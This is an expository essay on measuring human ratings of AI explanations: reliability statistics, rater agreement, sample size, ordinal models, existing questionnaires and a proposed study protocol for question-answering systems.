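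To test mental effort separately, a study needs to keep the answer and the evidence the same and change only the work of finding the evidence. In the 2022 study's version of this comparison, a system gave right answers with either just the right facts or all the source text. With all the source text, the average time per question rose from 41 to 75 seconds, but the effort rating only rose from 5.6 to 5.8. Participants saw only one version, so they may not have realised how much easier the task could have been. A within-subject design with a rating after each answer would be more sensitive, and effort discounting could show whether people would pay to avoid the longer version.

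Researchers can also have a different group of people rate each construct, so that nobody can copy a rating from one construct to another. Any remaining correlation between the groups' average ratings would have to come from the explanations themselves or from a reaction to them that the groups share.

Finally, researchers can measure each construct in more than one way, as Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 as a general test of discriminant validity. For example, a consistency rating should correlate more strongly with a test of how well people predict the system's answers than with a utility rating, because the consistency rating and the prediction test are meant to measure the same construct. But they may not correlate at all. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people's self-ratings correlated with how well they predicted the AI's decisions only when the explanations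 were fully correct.

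## How items, participants and statistics affect the ratings

Ratings of utility, consistency and mental effort can differ depending on when researchers ask, how many items they use, whom they recruit and how they analyse the answers, even if they define all three clearly.

### Rating each answer or the whole system

Ratings after each answer, like those for utility and consistency in the 2022 study, let researchers compare right answers with wrong ones, or long explanations with short ones. A single rating at the end, like the one for mental effort, doesn't allow such comparisons and depends on memory. Someone whose effort on five answers was 3, 3, 8, 3 and 3 averaged 4, but may mostly remember the 8 and report a 6. This would fit van Gog's finding that ratings at the end tend to be higher.

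Frequent rating makes a study longer and more tedious, and it draws attention to the explanation. Nourani and colleagues used a rating question mainly to make students look at the red boxes. Participants who have to rate every explanation probably read more carefully than ordinary users, so researchers may overestimate how much the explanations help in practice.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined both kinds of rating in a study of 286 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about short paragraphs with advice from a virtual agent, and on each question they rated how well they understood the advice and how much they agreed with it. After answering, they saw the correct answer and a running tally of their score, so they already knew how well they had done when they filled in the final questionnaires about trust and explainability.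 High scorers may have rated the explanations more favourably for that reason, as Shymanski and colleagues suspected in the pension experiment. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the correct answers until participants have given all their ratings.

### One item or several

With several items, researchers can compute Cronbach's alpha. If all items have the same spread, the formula is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

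Here *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Six such items have an alpha of 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. Alpha is higher with more items because random errors in the answers partly cancel out.

A single item has no alpha because there is no second item to correlate it with. It may still be reliable, which researchers could test by asking people to rate the same explanation again a week later. They cannot easily learn how well the item represents the construct. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) argue in *Perceived System Predictability* that a single item written for one study may well be valid, but that nobody has evidence that it is. This criticism also applies to the utility and consistency items they used in 2022.

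A high alpha is also limited evidence. If researchers added the statement "The explanation helps me decide whether the answer is right" to the utility item, the two would correlate almost perfectly and produce an excellent alpha, but the second would measure nothing new. Alpha also depends on what people rate. The six-item predictability scale that Schuff and colleagues developed had an alpha of 0.96 in one study and 0.87 in another, which implies average correlations between items of about 0.80 and 0.54. The systems in the first study differed greatly in how predictable they were, which probably spread out the ratings and raised the correlations.

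Using several items after every answer quickly becomes impractical. With three items for each of three constructs, a participant who judged 25 answers would have to give 225 ratings. Researchers could instead test several utility items in a pilot study and keep the one that correlates best with the others. The main study would then need only one utility item per answer, and there would be some evidence to support that item.

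### How far the 2022 raters agreed

Schuff and colleagues measured agreement between participants in the 2022 study with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Weighted kappa gives more weight to large disagreements, so a pair of ratings of 1 and 7 lowers it more than a pair of 5 and 6. It is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Weighted kappa was 0.42 for whether the answer was correct, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. The ratings also varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.88 for utility and 2.13 for consistency on seven-point scales.

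Agreement this low usually suggests poor data. If five people labelling photographs of cats and dogs agreed this little, researchers would discard the labels or rewrite the instructions. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted subjective ratings rather than clean labels for individual explanations, and that people are free to differ in what they find helpful. They add that researchers can still compare whole systems using suitable statistics, even when individual ratings are noisy.

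This is a reasonable defence of the utility ratings, because a geographer and someone who has never heard of the Kalahari should rate the same supporting facts differently. The defence is less convincing for correctness, since an answer about a desert's area is right or wrong whoever reads it. Kappa can also be low when people mostly agree. Suppose two people each accept 90 of 100 answers and disagree on 10. Chance alone would produce 18 disagreements, so kappa is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44, even though they agree on 90 per cent of the answers.

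The kappa values are also based on few shared questions. Each participant had 25 questions from a pool of 100, so if these were drawn at random, two people who rated the same system had only about six in common.

Schuff and colleagues also argue that explanation quality can be assessed objectively within a group of similar readers. This claim is harder to reconcile with the low agreement among their participants, who were all US crowd workers with a good record on the same platform. Perhaps these workers were not similar in the ways that matter, or they interpreted the items differently. Researchers could investigate by having each participant rate a few explanations twice. If each person's two ratings match, the disagreement reflects real differences between participants. If they don't, the problem is noise.

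### How much information 125 ratings contain

The 125 utility ratings for each system in the 2022 study came from only five people. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so 25 ratings from one person contain less information than 25 ratings from different people. A formula from survey research estimates how many independent ratings a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

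Here *n* is the total number of ratings, *m* is the number per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between ratings by the same person. Schuff and colleagues do not report ρ. If ρ was 0.3, the 125 ratings carried as much information as 125 / (1 + 24 × 0.3) = 125 / 8.2, or about 15 independent ratings.

More answers from each of the five people would hardly have helped, because the effective number could not exceed 5 / 0.3, or about 17, however many they gave. But if 25 people had each rated five answers, the same 125 ratings would have been equivalent to 125 / 2.2, or about 57, independent ones. The result depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the original design would have yielded about 37.

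If a system's five mental effort ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent interval around their average is:

± 2.78 × 1.5 / √5 = ± 1.9 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five ratings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A system with an average effort of 4.0 could therefore have a true average from about 2.1 to 5.9.

### What this means for ranking systems

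The ten real systems had average effort ratings between 4.0 and 5.8. Assuming the same standard deviation, two systems' averages would have to differ by about 2.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so researchers could not distinguish any two real systems by these ratings. To narrow the interval around each average to half a point either way, they would need about 37 people per system, or 555 for all 15.

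The utility ratings are only slightly better for ranking systems. Nine of the ten real systems had averages between 5.6 and 6.3. If ratings of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.5, then with 15 effective ratings per system, the margin of error for the difference between two systems would be at least 1.1 points, which is more than the spread of those nine averages. The constructed systems differed more, with utility rising by as much as 3.8 points when random facts were replaced with the right ones.

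Small differences can affect a ranking. The system that gave correct answers with exactly the relevant facts scored 83.3 for usability, while the one that showed all the text scored 85.8. This gap would have disappeared if one participant had chosen a number three points higher on one item. Schuff and colleagues interpret the rankings as a sign that participants' needs differed from those HotpotQA assumes, which may still be true.

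The proposed alternative to ranking by a single score, sorting systems into Pareto fronts, has the same weakness. A system belongs to the first front unless another system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This avoids having to weigh usability against effort. But the first front for human ratings includes the system that paired random answers with the right facts. Longformer, a real system, had better averages on every measure except effort, where it got 5.0 and the random-answer system got 4.6. Across five people, this difference totals two scale points. Another system, IRC, is also on the first front, although its published averages are no better than those of the system HGN on any measure, so its place must depend on a difference lost in rounding.

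### Why ordinal mixed models suit these ratings

Averaging ratings counts the step from 3 to 4 on a scale as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but participants may not see these steps as equal. Averages can also hide disagreement. A system that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the participants rate 3 and the other half rate 7.

An ordinal model uses only the order of the ratings. It assumes that each participant has some underlying level of agreement with the statement, and that six thresholds divide this level into the seven possible ratings. For each threshold *k*:

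log-odds of a rating above k = system + person + question − threshold k

Suppose an average participant gives system A a 6 or 7 half the time, so the log-odds are 0. If system B's value is 1 higher, the log-odds are 1, and the participant gives B a 6 or 7 about 73 per cent of the time. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between ratings can differ in size. This is useful when many ratings are close to the maximum, as the utility ratings of most real systems were.

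The model is "mixed" because it treats the participants and questions as samples from larger groups. The person term captures how generously each participant rates, and the question term captures how easy each question is to judge. With these terms, a system is less likely to look bad just because strict participants rated it, and 25 ratings from one person don't count as 25 independent pieces of evidence.

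A statistical model can't make up for having too few participants. If only five people rate each system, and each person sees only one system, researchers can't tell whether high ratings come from a good system or generous raters. A within-subject design, in which each person rates every system, largely avoids this problem.

### Shared questionnaires and how researchers use them

Researchers could use an existing questionnaire instead of writing their own items. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers with user studies and found that only 19 used an evaluation framework that appeared in at least one other study in the sample. The review covered systems for text and tables, not images or chatbots. Its search terms favoured studies of trust and understanding, which are popular constructs for which established scales should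 have been comparatively easy to find.

Four studies in the review used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, but none used it in its original form. Two kept eight of its nine items with a five-point response scale, one kept five items with a seven-point response scale, and one did not report which items it used. These differences make the results hard to compare, and evidence for the original scale may not apply to the altered versions.

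The scale's items cover how well people understand the system and whether the explanation is satisfying, useful, and sufficiently detailed and complete. A 2023 revision has seven items. Silva and colleagues note that the scale relies on the judgement of explainable AI experts and argue that it is not designed for untrained people. Experts may not notice which words confuse lay readers, even though they can judge whether the items cover the right topics.

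Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020, modelling it on a well-known usability questionnaire. People rate ten items, such as whether the explanations helped them understand causality and whether they needed support to understand the explanations. The example in the original paper, a tool for estimating medical risk, shows how to use the scale but gives little evidence of what it measures.

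Silva and colleagues built their own survey because they found no validated one for lay users. They compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation, then ran a factor analysis of the survey answers and found three groups of items, which they named transparency, usability and simulatability. Each group had an alpha between 0.81 and 0.83. Survey scores correlated with trust and with the number of questions people answered correctly. They describe the link with performance as strong but report it as p = 0.01, a level that a simple correlation of about 0.15 would reach with 286 people. They also found the three groups in the same data they used to test the survey, and leave validation in new studies to future work.

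### How to build a scale step by step

The Perceived System Predictability scale has the most thoroughly documented development of these questionnaires. It measures how able people feel to predict what a system will do. Schuff and colleagues developed it in six steps:

1. They asked 20 crowd workers what it means to understand an AI system. Most mentioned predictability without being prompted. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict a system. Their comments suggested that it matters how much of the system's behaviour a person has seen and how regular that behaviour is.
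2. They wrote 60 possible items based on the comments and on research about uncertainty.
3. Six experts rated each item for relevance and clarity. The researchers removed 21 items and added one, leaving 40.
4. Twenty crowd workers restated the items in their own words and explained their ratings. After removing, merging and rewriting items, the researchers had 16.
5. Five more people tested the revised items, which reduced the number to 12.
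6. Two hundred people rated these 12 items after seeing how a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers kept six, dropping two that were almost interchangeable with others, three that were too similar in content or less closely related to the rest, and one that did not fit their theory.

In step 4, some participants described their opinion as neutral but chose 5 on the seven-point scale, where the neutral point was 4. The researchers therefore labelled all seven points, with "neither agree nor disagree" for 4. The same problem could affect many studies. In the 2022 study, the utility and consistency items had labels only at the ends, so some of the 5s may also have meant "neutral".

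In the experiment with shapes, the researchers varied how many examples people saw and how regularly the system behaved, and the ratings changed accordingly. The most predictable version scored two points higher than the most random one, although four of the ten pairs of versions did not differ significantly. These results are better evidence of validity than alpha because they show that scores change when the measured property changes.

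A second study, with a simple classifier of restaurant reviews, was less encouraging. After seeing 20 examples, 200 people predicted the system's decisions on new sentences. The system was wrong on half of these, so people could not succeed just by giving their own judgment of each sentence. Their ratings of how predictable the system was had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of decisions they predicted correctly. Adding randomness to the system made people's predictions worse but did not lower their ratings. Heatmaps led to higher ratings than bar charts of the same word scores, but not to significantly better predictions.

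Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that the ratings predicted accuracy in a model that also included trust, response time and other factors. When they modelled the ratings instead, accuracy had no significant effect. A relationship that depends this much on the choice of model is a weak reason to use the ratings instead of a prediction test. The researchers suggest, more plausibly, that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the system.

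The scale may also be less distinct than it seems. It correlated at 0.86 with SIPA, an older questionnaire on transparency, understandability and predictability. That is nearly as strongly as the scale's own three parts correlated with each other in the shape study, at about 0.89.

None of these questionnaires covers utility, consistency and mental effort together:

| Questionnaire | Utility | Consistency | Mental effort |
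|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Partly, as usefulness | Partly, as understanding of the system | No |
| System Causability Scale | No | Partly, as understanding of causes | Only indirectly, as needing support |
| Silva and colleagues' survey | Not directly | Partly, as transparency and simulatability | Not directly |
| Perceived System Predictability | No | Partly, as feeling able to predict the system | No |

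For mental effort, researchers can use NASA-TLX or the Paas scale, which leaves utility as the largest gap.

### Who gives the ratings

Participants' knowledge of AI can change which explanations they prefer. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students in an AI course with 53 crowd workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in plain language, one only announced its moves, and one displayed the unlabeled numbers that determined its choices.

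Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable their explanations were and how intelligent they seemed. Overall, the robot that gave reasons came first and the one that displayed numbers came last. But the AI students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about 2.2 times those of the crowd workers. They also ranked it as more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, while the crowd workers showed no clear preference on intelligence.

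The students could not have learned much from the numbers, because nobody had told them what the numbers meant or which move each belonged to. Their training may have made numbers look informative. Researchers who recruited only such students could conclude that raw numbers make a system seem smarter than a plain statement does. Developers might then add raw numbers to a product whose users gain nothing from them.

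The groups differed in more than AI knowledge. One was made up of university students and the other of online workers, and the smaller group was less likely to produce significant results. Participants also ranked the robots instead of rating them. Ranks aren't affected by some people rating more generously than others, but they don't show whether first place was far ahead of second. Ehsan and colleagues analysed the ranks with an ordinal model. A standard ordinal model treats every rank as independent, but each person gave 15 ranks, and only one robot could come first in each ranking.

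Researchers often have to choose between recruiting suitable participants and recruiting enough of them. In the review by Kim and colleagues, 33 of 77 user studies recruited lay people who were not the intended users of the system, and these studies averaged 165 participants. The 26 studies with expert users, such as doctors and teachers, averaged 24. For the Ghanzi question, crowd workers are reasonable stand-ins for the public, but their ratings would be weak evidence of how useful the same explanations are to an editor at an atlas publisher.

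### A model protocol

The following protocol compares two kinds of explanation for a question-answering system. It pairs each rating with something participants do:

| Construct | Rating | Behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." | Right and wrong answers accepted, converted to d′ and compared with answers shown without an explanation |
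| Consistency | "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer." | Accuracy in predicting the system's answer to an altered question |
| Mental effort | Effort invested in judging the answer, on the nine-point Paas scale | Time taken to judge the answer, reported with accuracy |

1. **Test the items.** Ask about ten of the intended readers to restate each item in their own words, and rewrite any that they misunderstand. Label every point on the scales.
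2. **Recruit enough people.** Sixty participants could each judge 24 answers, with eight shown without an explanation and eight with each kind. If ρ is 0.3, this gives about 155 effective judgements per condition, about ten times as many as each system had in 2022.
3. **Balance the answers.** Make half of the answers in each condition wrong, and rotate the questions between conditions so that neither kind of explanation gets the easier ones. Before showing each answer, ask whether the participant already knows it.
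4. **Record the verdict first.** Participants accept or reject the answer, then rate their effort and, if they saw an explanation, its utility and consistency. They don't learn which answers were right until the study is over.
5. **Test understanding.** For half of the answers in each condition, participants also predict how the system will answer an altered version of the question. Choose alterations for which the system is wrong about half the time, so that knowing the subject isn't enough.
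6. **Analyse ratings and behaviour separately.** Use ordinal mixed models for the ratings and mixed models for two outcomes for the verdicts and predictions. Report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

If one kind of explanation gets higher utility ratings but d′ is no higher, researchers can report that participants preferred it, but not that it helped them judge the answers.
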